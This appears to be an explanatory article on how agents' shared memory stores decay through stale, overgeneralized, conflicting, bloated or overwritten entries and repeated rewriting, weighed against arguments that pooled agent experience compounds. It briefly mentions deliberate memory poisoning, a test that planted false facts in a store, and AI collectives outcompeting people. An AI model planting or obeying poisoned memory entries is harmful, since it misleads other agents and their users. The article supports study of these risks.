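# How the shared memory of AI agents degrades, and whether this limits what they learn together

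## What a shared memory store is and how its entries go wrong

A shared memory store is a collection of text or code, outside a language model, that several AI agents can read and write. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, acting through tools such as a command line or web browser, looking at the result and acting again. Each item in the store, called an entry, may be one line, such as the command that runs a project's tests, or a whole program. Even without an attacker, months of ordinary work can fill a store with entries that are outdated or wrong, or that interfere with each other. Researchers disagree about whether this decay limits how much agents can learn from one another.

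Agents need a store because the model they run on doesn't change while they work. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The context window, which holds the text a model can take in at once, lasts only for a session. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the manual for one commercial store, an agent by default starts each session without anything it built up in the last one. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that spends an hour discovering a required build flag and has to discover it again in the next session.

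A longer context window helps only partly, because models attend less well to long inputs and sessions still end. The model could also be retrained on each new experience, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists three drawbacks: heavy computation, a risk that the model loses general abilities, and no reliable way to undo a mistake. A text file has none of these problems. An agent can add a line in a second, and a person can delete it.

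### The memory cycle

An agent might be asked to fix a failing test. As it works, the software around it records every action and observation, along with the outcome. This unedited record is called an episode. A model, often the one the agent runs on, then reads the episode and writes a lesson, which is a general rule or piece of advice such as "Start the local database before running the tests." The lesson goes into the store, though some systems require it to pass an admission test first.

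Weeks later, a different agent gets a similar task. Retrieval software compares the task with the entries, often by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and puts the closest few into the agent's prompt. The agent acts on them. Its attempt becomes a new episode, a model writes a new lesson from it, and the cycle repeats.

In the notation of *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, one turn of the cycle is

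Mₜ₊₁ = T(Mₜ, eₜ; πₜ)

where Mₜ is the state of the store at time t, eₜ is the new experience, πₜ is the policy for handling it (add it, merge it, revise something older, throw it away) and T is the operation that produces the next state. A change in M is not yet learning. The new entry still has to reach a later agent and improve what that agent does, and it can fail at either point. The formula also takes one experience at a time. When two agents finish together, two experiences meet the same Mₜ, and the formula gives no rule for combining them.

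Agents write new entries based on episodes that earlier entries influenced, so errors can spread through the store. This is called error propagation. When an agent follows a wrong entry, the lesson recorded from that episode may repeat the error in different words, so deleting the original entry may not be enough to remove it.

### What goes into a store

Besides lessons, a store can keep raw episodes, facts (such as which framework a project uses) and skills. Skills are reusable procedures in text or code, each with a description that agents use to select it. The same event can produce all four kinds of entry. For example, a difficult deployment can leave a record of the episode, a fact about the server, a lesson about checking the configuration first and perhaps a script that checks it.

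Episodes, facts and skills go wrong in different ways. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, finds that episodes are long and noisy, and that their main problem is that they accumulate. Facts go stale and contradict each other. Skills are riskier because an agent runs them, so a procedure from one successful attempt can do damage in a situation that it no longer fits. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM point out that a store should also treat the three differently, by updating facts, leaving episodes untouched and consolidating procedures. Consolidating means that a model rewrites episodes or older lessons into fewer, more general ones.

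Current stores descend largely from designs of 2023 and 2024:

- Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent write a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before retrying the same task, usually keeping no more than three.
- Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave an agent in the video game Minecraft a growing library of programs, which it stored once a second instance of the model had judged the task complete and later found by their descriptions.
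- Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, carried lessons from task to task in a list of rules that a model could extend, edit, upvote or downvote, dropping any rule whose count fell to zero.
- Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, extracted routines from successful sessions on websites and put placeholders where the particulars had been, so that "dry cat food" became "{product-name}".

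*Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which presents a more recent consolidation system, lists the last of these alongside newer stores such as Memp, which keeps stepwise procedures; ReasoningBank, which keeps reasoning traces; and Mem0, which keeps small facts.

Memory in Reflexion had little chance to degrade, because three notes by one agent about one task don't have time to go out of date or interfere with each other. Later designs dropped these limits one by one to reuse experience more widely. A store in Anthropic's product holds up to 10,000 entries, and many sessions can write to it.

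### A worked example: coding agents with one store

Suppose a company has a dozen coding agents working on its repositories, the folders that hold each project's code and history. The agents are competent and honest, and they all read from and write to the same memory store.

Suppose that in March an agent works out that the payments project runs its tests with the command "make test-all", and writes this down. In June the developers move the project to a new build tool. The entry is now stale: it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. If the old command produces an error, the next agent finds out that something is wrong. If the command still runs but covers only half the tests, the agent reports success and nobody notices the problem for a while. GitHub (2026), describing the memory it built for its Copilot coding agents, gives a subtler example. An agent may record a logging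 convention from a branch, a side copy of the code, that developers later change or never merge.

A second agent spends a week in the website project, where developers commit generated files (code written by a program) along with their own. It stores the rule "Always commit generated files." The observation was correct, but it came from one repository and the rule covers all of them. This is a mistaken or overgeneralized entry, meaning one that is faulty from the start. Other examples are a guess stored as a fact and an accidental success turned into a strategy. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for agent software, points out that a user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a permanent preference for it.

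Overgeneralization is close to the generality that designers want. The prompt in ExpeL tells the model to leave individual trials out of its rules because "all the rules should be GENERALLY APPLICABLE". These rules transfer better to new tasks, but they also lack qualifiers such as "in the website project" that would show a reader where the rules apply. A related fault is the out-of-scope entry, a valid entry that an agent misjudges and applies to a case it does not cover.

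A third agent at the company is working on payments. In that project the build server creates the generated files, and a committed copy breaks the build, so the agent writes "Never commit generated files." This rule contradicts the earlier one. Each is well formed, but no agent can follow both, which researchers call a semantic conflict. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the same risk for any memory pool that every agent can read and write to. An agent in another project may retrieve either rule, or both, and Jayaram and colleagues expect such an agent to oscillate between them. Each rule was right for the project its writer was working on, and naming the project in each rule would remove the conflict.

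Suppose a login test sometimes times out. Over the summer, agents run into it repeatedly, and each leaves a note advising a retry. By September the store holds forty near-duplicates of that note and one entry that explains the actual cause, a wrong time-zone setting. If retrieval returns the five entries closest to "login test failing", all five may well be versions of the retry advice. The store is bloated, meaning that true, harmless entries keep a better one from being retrieved. Jayaram and colleagues describe the same effect with a one-line preference, "always target Java 11", which was still in the store but stopped surfacing after a week of verbose tool logs outnumbered it.

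Two measurements come from agents that kept their own notes rather than sharing a store. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports one experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model may simply have been better at the task, so the file count alone proves little. In another case, software that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle retrieved the right one on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. The software picked just six entries before it had seen the puzzle, so some of the misses were due to the selection method rather than the size of the store.

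The last kind of accident happens when two agents write at the same time. For example, two agents open the company's release checklist at the same moment. One adds "back up the database" and saves. The other, still working from the old text, adds "warn the support team" and saves over it. The backup step is lost, and neither agent gets an error message. If the software merges the two edits instead, it can garble the entry into text that neither agent wrote. Entries are easily lost through simultaneous writing. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, four agents wrote to one shared item under a rule that the latest save wins, and all 20 trials produced silent overwrites.

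Such collisions become more likely as companies run more agents at the same time. *CoAgent* (2026) cites products that run teams of sub-agents in parallel, including one that uses up to a hundred on a single job. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that agents can work on the same store at once without overwriting each other, and the company's manual describes a check that programmers can use to reject an edit if the entry has changed since the editor read it. This check would have preserved the backup step, but it would not have helped with the two rules on generated files, because they are in separate entries.

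Most of the damage at this company would be easy to repair if each entry carried its provenance, the record of who wrote it, when, and from what evidence. A maintainer could then trace "Always commit generated files" to a week in the website project and add the missing words, rather than face two conflicting sentences with no grounds for choosing between them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit et al., 2026) lists "provenance collapse" as a separate failure, alongside the spread of stale entries, persistent contradictions, and leaks to agents without permission to read.

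Deliberate poisoning is a different problem from the one in the company's store, where everyone meant well. An attacker plants an entry designed to do harm while looking innocent, so the defense depends on who may write to the store and whom to trust. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalog of 36 ways agent workflows fail, also lists memory poisoning separately from outdated memory and conflicting knowledge. The remedies overlap a little, because checking an entry against the evidence can expose a lie as well as an honest error.

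### One writer or many

A wrong note in a shared store reaches every reader, instead of spoiling only one agent's work as it would in private notes. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, writes that a wrong fact used to make one person repeat an explanation, and now it burdens the whole team. A shared store also has more writers. Jayaram and colleagues count the agent itself, its user, other agents and the organization with its policies, and a plain store has no rule for which of them should prevail when they disagree.

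But more readers also means more chances that one of them notices an error. GitHub's system relies on this, and stores every fact with citations to particular lines of code. GitHub instructs agents to check those lines before using a fact, to store a corrected version if the code contradicts it, and to store the fact again with a new date if it holds. GitHub tested this by planting false facts whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. The agents caught and corrected them in all test cases.

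That is evidence from a store that several kinds of agent write to, though planted facts with broken citations are among the easiest errors to catch. A citation check would probably catch the stale test command if its citation pointed to the old build file. It would miss "Always commit generated files", because the cited lines in the website project do support that rule. GitHub avoids that particular error by restricting each memory to the repository it came from, but this also prevents agents from using good lessons in other repositories.

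Direct tests of sharing are rare. In the early designs, a single agent wrote to its own store. In the Voyager experiment, a different agent, AutoGPT, completed 4 of 12 attempts at new tasks with Voyager's finished library and none without it, but AutoGPT only read from the library. One exception is *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), in which two different agent systems contributed to one bank of experience. Entries from the other system raised the original system's average score by 2.1 to 3.2 points across eleven benchmarks. According to *S-Bus*, the widely used commercial memory systems assume that each item has one writer. Results from one agent using its own notes can show that a kind of decay exists, but not how fast it spreads among many agents or how often one of them would have corrected it.

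Researchers have studied the upkeep of agent memory less than its accumulation. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages of memory each covers. Retrieval came up in 269 and writing in 200, against 88 for auditing, 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback, which means undoing a bad change and its effects. None reported how well recovery from a corrupted store had worked or what resources it had taken. Only 23 had shared and multi-agent memory as their main subject. Ding and colleagues describe these counts as scoped estimates, not a census of the field. Still, most of their search rounds targeted work on upkeep and control, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from overlooking such work. The imbalance is also shrinking, as the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 percent to 46 percent between 2023 and 2026. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory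 System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats agent memory as a data management system and finds that systematic evaluation from that angle is missing.

### Four views of the problem

The most hopeful researchers think pooled experience compounds, because every agent starts from what the others have worked out and adds to it. A second group thinks rewriting degrades the store, because each time a model turns episodes into lessons, and lessons into broader lessons, it loses detail and adds error, until the store may do more harm than good. Others accept that stores decay but think maintenance, such as admission tests, pruning and versioning, can keep the decay under control. Some would move well-tested experience out of the store and train it into the model's weights, where no agent has to search for it.

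## The case that pooled experience compounds

People can pass on only part of what they learn at work, and only slowly, by explaining or demonstrating it, whereas copies of one AI model might share everything they learn. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Current models lack this ability, which researchers call continual learning. If a developer supplied it, Patel argued, copies of a model could work throughout the economy, each learning its own job. The copies could then "amalgamate their learnings", giving a single model experience of every job in the world.

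Patel called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The phrase "intelligence explosion" usually refers to AI systems that design smarter successors, which then design even smarter ones. In Patel's version, once the model can learn on the job, further gains come from experience and don't require a better algorithm. He thought such a model might in effect become a superintelligence "quite rapidly". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the essay that this might take longer if learning from few examples requires a lot of computation.

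### What Patel changed his mind about

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* still predicts billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings". It borrows a mechanism from researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents go out to work and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model that absorbs it in batches. But Patel now expected no runaway gains for the first lab to make progress on continual learning, because rivals would copy each partial advance and each additional working copy of the model would teach it less than the one before. His timeline hardly changed from June, when he had put even odds on human-like on-the-job learning by 2032. In December he thought it might take another five to ten years.

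In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel gives more weight to the advantage of being ahead. He expects the best model to attract the most demanding work, receive the most feedback and improve further. Customers would find it hard to leave, since switching models would be like firing an employee who has months of context. The two essays are compatible, because the lab with the most copies could still lead even if each extra copy taught it less. But they suggest different futures for competition, and Patel doesn't reconcile them.

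Patel has never thought that current models can learn this way. His example, in both June 2025 and August 2026, is a saxophone lesson in which a student tries to play, fails, and leaves notes for the next student, who has never played either. He argues that no matter how many students take a turn, no set of notes will let the last one play well on the first try. At some point the experience has to go into the brain, which for a model means its weights. The students' notes are much like a shared memory store, so Patel doubts that pooled notes are enough, even though he made the best-known argument for pooled learning.

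The comparison works best for skills that are hard to describe. Patel allows that text summaries may hold up better in software engineering, though even there he found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an optimization after the reason for it had dropped out of a summary. Still, some knowledge can be used without practice, such as the command that runs a project's tests. A store can also hold programs, which an agent can run without mastering the skills behind them. Notes could therefore still compound in work that consists largely of text and code. The heads of AI companies also disagree about continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence shares Patel's concern, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has sounded more hopeful.

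### How fast pooled learning could go

Today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a person ever processes, so a few thousand deployments might teach them little. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that this problem will be solved before AI spreads through the economy, because AI systems will first take over AI research and find a learning algorithm about as efficient as a person's. Experience could then be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of it.

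Pooling experience saves calendar time. No person can have ten years' experience with a technique that appeared last month, but 3,650 copies of a model could put in ten years of practice between them in a day. Forethought makes a similar point about thousands of copies practicing a new idea in parallel. The saving is smaller for knowledge specific to one role, where the AI has a single person to watch.

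Companies may also refuse to share their data, because it often protects them from competitors and an AI trained on it could end up working for those competitors. Forethought gives the example of three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4, leaving the other two with less than they started with. Even a deal among all three is unstable, because at least one firm would get $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out.

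Forethought expects many firms to settle for exclusive deals, in which the AI learns from a company's data and works only for that company. This is slower than pooling across firms, but Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the burst of automated research. So pooled learning could be very fast inside one organization, but its speed between organizations would depend on how quickly they could agree on contracts and build trust.

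The timetable depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has yet. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says developing one will probably take new paradigms, though optimists such as Forethought's Tom Davidson expect them soon. Part of the argument already applies. Models learn from far fewer examples in the prompt than in training, as Forethought notes, and a memory store supplies its entries through the prompt, so a single good entry can change what the next agent does.

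In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that AI systems confined to a data center could tell whether a new learning algorithm was better if they had no real problems to test it on. For most jobs, he argues, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps: "There is no Github for closing a Series B," a round of startup funding. Simulation can't fill the gap, because the missing information includes how customers and rivals will respond. If Reed is right, experience from deployment is more valuable because nothing can replace it, but some of it will come slowly. A thousand agents can negotiate a thousand contracts this week, but it will take five years to learn which contracts hold up that long.

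Shared learning matters for AI risk because it is one reason to think that large AI populations could outcompete people. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat large collectives of AI systems as one possible route to superintelligence, and count the sharing of experience between instances among the advantages of digital minds. They calculate that if current trends lasted another decade, then for every instance developers run today, they could run more instances than there are people on Earth. If those instances shared what they learned, each could draw on the experience of all the others instead of having to learn everything on its own. Such a population would also be hard to test in advance because, as Stephanie Chan points out in a conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, many evaluation and alignment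 methods assume a single static model.

### Why a thousand agents see more than one

Part of the case needs no forecast. Suppose a certain situation, such as a login failure caused by a wrong time zone, turns up in one task in 1,000. An agent that has done one task has met it with probability 0.1 percent. If 1,000 agents have done one task each and share notes, the probability that at least one of them has met it is

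1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. An agent working alone would need 1,000 tasks to reach the same figure. This assumes that the tasks are independent. Agents that all work on one small project will mostly run into the same things.

For a later agent to benefit, an agent that meets the situation must also write a correct entry, and the later agent must find it. If each of these two steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance that the later agent benefits drops from 63 percent to about 44 percent.

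Each additional thousand agents also adds less. With a second thousand, the chance that at least one agent has met the situation rises from 63 to 86 percent, and with a third thousand it rises to 95 percent. By then the store holds, on average, three accounts of the same event. Patel argues that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggests that the gains may follow a power law in the number of instances, so that each further step of improvement requires multiplying the instances rather than adding a fixed number.

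A long tail of rare situations would produce such a law. Suppose the frequency of situations falls with the square of their rank, so that the tenth most common is a hundred times rarer than the most common. The share of tasks involving a situation no agent has met then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks done so far. To halve that share, the agents have to do four times as many tasks. Rare situations may not matter much in routine consulting, but in scientific research even the billionth agent might come across something important.

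The gains from coverage alone therefore add up but level off. For experience to compound, entries have to help agents reach problems they wouldn't otherwise have reached. An agent that inherits a working deployment script can spend its session on whatever breaks next, and add an entry about that. Direct tests of sharing are too rare to show how often this happens with many agents.

### A guarantee for a growing library

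Wang (2025), in *Memento 2*, turned the coverage argument into a theorem, and Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, built a system on it. The theorem describes one agent with a fixed model and a growing store, M. In each situation s the agent retrieves a stored case, and the model acts with that case in view. The theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one:

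maxₛ |V\*(s) − V_M(s)| ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × (ε(r_M) + δ_M)

- V\*(s) is the total reward that the best possible agent can expect from situation s, and V_M(s) is what the agent with store M can expect.
- r_M is the coverage radius, the distance from the worst-covered situation to its nearest stored case.
- ε(r_M) is the generalization error, which limits how far the model's choice of action can be from the best choice when its case lies within that radius.
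- δ_M is the retrieval error, the chance that the agent gets a case farther away than the nearest one, in the situation where this is most likely.
- R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the proof, the model's choice is off by at most ε when retrieval works. When retrieval fails, which happens with probability at most δ, the choice is off by at most 1, the greatest possible distance between two sets of probabilities. The error in any one choice is therefore at most ε + δ. Multiplying this by the fraction in front gives a bound on the reward lost over a whole task.

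As the library grows, the nearest stored case gets closer to the new task, so the generalization error falls. *Memento-Skills* argues that retrieval error falls too, because a fuller library is more likely to contain something relevant. If both errors reach zero, the agent does as well as possible without any change to its model. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the entries, so a thousand agents could fill a shared library much faster than one. This makes the argument the closest thing to a proof that pooling experience helps.

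The entries have to be correct, though. Wang assumes that any stored case close to the current situation moves the model toward the best action. At the company with a dozen coding agents, the rule "Always commit generated files" looks close to the payments agent's situation but moves it away from the best action. Wang's cases are raw episodes, which at least record what happened. Memento-Skills stores skills that a model has written and rewritten, so Wang's guarantee applies to them only if the rewriting keeps them correct.

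The environment also has to stay the same. *MemRL* (2026), which contains a similar proof for a system that scores memories by their results, explicitly assumes that the expected reward for using a given memory on a given task never changes. A new build tool can violate this assumption. MemRL's scores would adjust because recent results gradually outweigh old ones, but only for memories that agents keep retrieving.

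Retrieval is the weakest part of the case. Wang's theorem requires retrieval error to shrink to zero, but a growing store doesn't ensure that, and in a bloated one the error can even rise. When *Memento-Skills* tested its retrieval software on real tasks, the top choice was an appropriate skill 58 percent of the time. If the other 42 percent counts as retrieval error, the theorem guarantees nothing for most long tasks. With γ at 0.9, for instance, the two errors must add up to less than 0.1 before the formula rules out even the worst possible performance.

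Wang's proof that a single agent learns what to retrieve requires the memory store to change slowly compared with that learning. A thousand agents writing to the store at once would make it change quickly, a difficulty the single-agent theory doesn't address.

The system's results are better than the guarantee would suggest. *Memento-Skills* started with five basic skills and let one system revise and extend its own library while it practiced on training questions. The system then answered new questions from two benchmarks:

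| Benchmark | Skills after training | Test score with skill revision | Test score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (practical questions that need web browsing and other tools) | 41 | 66.0% | 52.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in eight subjects) | 235 | 38.7% | 17.9% |

These gains are large, but the comparison system also retrieved from a store, so they measure the value of improving skills rather than of having a memory. During training, a judge compared each answer with the correct one, which agents at work seldom have. The gains also slowed. On Humanity's Last Exam, training accuracy rose from 30.8 to 54.5 percent over three further rounds, with the biggest jump in the first. *Memento-Skills* interprets the slowdown as a sign that the library was approaching full coverage, but running out of useful revisions would produce the same slowdown.

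The benchmarks differed most in how far skills carried over to new questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the system often reused a skill from one biology question on another. GAIA's questions have little in common, and most of the skills the system improved in training were never used in the test. A shared store may likewise bring large gains to agents that do related work and little to agents whose jobs barely overlap, even if there are a thousand of them.

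## The case that rewriting experience into lessons corrupts it

The guarantee for a growing library holds only if its entries are correct, and a second group of researchers doubts that they stay correct for long. Agents tend to copy what they retrieve, including mistakes. A model that keeps revising its lessons can also make good ones worse, so a library may degrade even when all the experience behind it was sound.

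### Agents copy what they retrieve

Some of the early evidence comes from stores that held no lessons, only past tasks and the outputs an agent had produced for them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, each with its own store of this kind. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, another planned a car's path a few seconds ahead, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

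Before each task, the software retrieved one to four similar records as examples. The more a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent's output matched the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following". It makes good examples useful, but it also carries errors from bad examples into new outputs.

To see how much this matters, they compared four rules for what may enter the store. The scores are percentages of tasks done correctly.

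| What enters the store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Whatever a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Only outputs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The patient-records agent that stored everything ended with 2,411 records and did worse than it would have with its original 100. A strict rule for admitting records more than doubled its accuracy. But the rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, which few deployed agents have. Approval by a language model is more realistic, but the driving agent did worse with it than when it added nothing.

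To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples as before but replaced its old outputs with the correct paths. Performance improved immediately. When everything was stored, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between the two versions widened as the agent worked, as expected if errors were propagating. The gap closed under strict admission. Two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, showed the same copying and the same benefit from strict admission, but they were not tested with the rule of storing everything.

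Deletion helped too, provided the judge was reliable. One rule deleted a stored record once the agent had retrieved it several times with poor results on average. Combined with strict admission, this rule raised accuracy on patient records from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. When a second rule also deleted records that the agent rarely retrieved, the store shrank from 1,012 records to 248 and accuracy held at 42.9 percent. When a language model was the judge, its errors affected which records were deleted as well as which were kept, and the first rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

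So errors can spread through a store of plain records even when nothing is rewritten. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists later studies in which mistakes entered the store in other ways, including one where agents graded their own wrong episodes too generously and then reused them.

### What repeated rewriting does to a store

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined whether a memory store can degrade even when it is built from good experience. Much of their work used existing benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text game), ScienceWorld (school science experiments, also in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and AppWorld (everyday apps like those on a phone).

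They also built their own, ARC-AGI Stream, from puzzles with colored grids. The model sees pairs of input and output grids and writes a program that turns each input into its output. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest", with one of seven operations, such as recoloring. Because the researchers know which puzzles belong together, they can see when a model confuses puzzles from different groups.

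The main comparison was between two ways of turning the same episodes into lessons. In one, a model read all the episodes and wrote its lessons in a single pass. In the other, the model received the episodes in small batches and revised its lessons after each batch. The second is closer to how working agents usually gain experience, a little at a time. On ALFWorld, the lessons revised in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than those written in a single pass.

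Streamed lessons often helped at first. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the test ended at update 100. On WebShop, an agent succeeded 64 percent of the time with routines that Agent Workflow Memory had extracted from 8 examples, but 20 percent of the time with routines from 128, the same as with no memory. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a different memory system, reports that the systems it compared with its own showed the same rise and fall, ending below the no-memory baseline.

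Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and gave them back to it one at a time, with correct solutions. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten passes, it could solve only 10 of the 19 when given its lessons. When it consolidated all 19 at once, it solved nearly all of them. The material was about as good as it could be, since the model could already solve the puzzles and had the correct solutions.

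Over ten repeated runs, accuracy on the 19 puzzles averaged 70.0 percent after consolidation in one pass and 55.8 percent after streaming, a gap of 14 points rather than more than 40. A wider test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Its accuracy on them averaged 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after the first pass of streamed updates and 38.5 percent after the tenth.

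After the first pass, GPT-5.4 could already no longer solve 11 of the 33 puzzles in any of the ten runs. Its average success rate had barely changed, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed this loss. It must therefore have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83 percent of the time, which means the lessons had made it more reliable on some of them.

### Do stronger models avoid the decline?

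In these tests, GPT-5.4 had to follow a fixed procedure for updating its memory. A capable agent might do better if it could organize its memory as it liked. Zhang and colleagues tried this with four models, each running as a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete anything in its store. The scores are percentages of 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
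| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 started highest and had the least to gain. Its best score was one puzzle above its score without memory, and its final score was five puzzles below. Measuring each decline from the best of several checkpoints exaggerates it slightly, because the best score is partly luck, but that can't explain why two of the models finished below where they started. Claude Sonnet 5 kept nearly half of its gain.

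Performance may at least decline less with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues ran seven published memory systems with both GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5, and every system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. The average loss across the seven on WebShop was about 13 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 3 with Claude Sonnet 5, and on AppWorld it was 20 and 11. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that the size of the decline depends on which model does the rewriting.

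Long prompts don't explain the drop in performance, because padding them to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than 4 points. Better instructions helped only in part. An automatic search for a better prompt raised the score with a badly degraded store from 47.9 to 66.3 percent, and the winning prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint".

The damage also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on new tasks erases older abilities from its weights. Here the tasks stayed the same, and the memory stores filled with claims that had never been true.

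### How good lessons turn bad

Zhang and colleagues read through the stores and found that in many cases a model had merged experiences that didn't belong together. After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, one store had shrunk to a single entry: treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. This works for some puzzles with frames. Another puzzle only required removing every object of one color, and GPT-5.4 solved all ten of its test grids without memory. When given the entry, GPT-5.4 followed the frame recipe, produced an empty grid and got none of the ten right.

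In a long run on ALFWorld, GPT-5-nano built up 50 entries, then merged them in one update into what it called "a single, repeatable loop" for every kind of chore. Afterward, the strongest of three models that read the store completed 24 of 48 tasks, down from 37, though it still did better than without memory. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), which draws lessons from a deployed memory system, supports the same concern, known as "context collapse", and notes that the designers of ACE, one of the seven systems, chose small incremental updates to avoid it.

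The models were able to tell the puzzles apart. When GPT-5.4 could keep raw examples, it built a tidy collection that covered all six selection rules, but it needed 568 puzzles to do so. A model that must write a lesson after every eight puzzles has to decide which puzzles belong together long before it has seen enough of them.

Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, 8 of the 48 test tasks required the agent to look at an object under a desk lamp. After 200 rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-nano, 21 of the 38 entries in the store opened with advice to light up objects with the lamp, whatever the task. The store had also lost the useful tip that an agent can cool something at the fridge without putting it inside.

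Rewriting can gradually remove the important detail from a lesson. GPT-5-mini wrote a lesson from a puzzle about recoloring the largest object, and the first version mentioned "max size". After 50 rewrites, the lesson referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which could mean size, height or almost anything else. This differs from the rule "Always commit generated files", from the company with a dozen coding agents, which lacked its qualifier from the start.

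Votes offer little protection against this corruption. In one run of ExpeL, the system whose rules gain or lose votes, the top rule ended with 99 of them. It had begun as specific advice about examining one object with another, but by the end it recommended "actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would try to do anyway. Each edit added a vote, and the count wasn't reset when the rule's meaning changed, so most of the votes were for earlier versions that gave different advice. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* instead counts how many times the system has independently arrived at the same lesson, and preserves that count when lessons merge.

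Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a single vague lesson by removing one of eight routines from a WebShop memory store. The routine was an instruction to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". Without it, GPT-5.4-mini made 14 perfect purchases in 50 attempts instead of 7, GPT-5-mini made 23 instead of 18, and both turned fewer than half as many pages. These were single runs, but because only one entry changed, they are better evidence of cause than a general decline would be. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also finds that broad, underspecified lessons do more harm than specific ones outside the task they came from.

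Narrow experience produced the opposite fault. When a model repeatedly saw puzzles from only one family, its lessons fitted those exact puzzles and failed on simple variations. In an ALFWorld run with more varied tasks, one similarly narrow lesson was to put a mug straight into the cabinet once it was hot, although other heating tasks end at a countertop or a shelf.

Some lessons had no basis at all. In one run, researchers let GPT-5.4 read failed attempts as well as successful ones, hoping it would discard bad advice. Instead, it treated a recurring bug in the failed programs as a deliberate technique and wrote a rule about shifting the strokes of "glyph-like" objects. No puzzle worked that way, yet two of the five entries in the final memory described this rule. Such false claims can persist as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory, a problem that *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency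 bias."

### Raw episodes or lessons?

If each rewrite loses something, keeping the episodes unchanged might work better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI Stream by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory after each puzzle.

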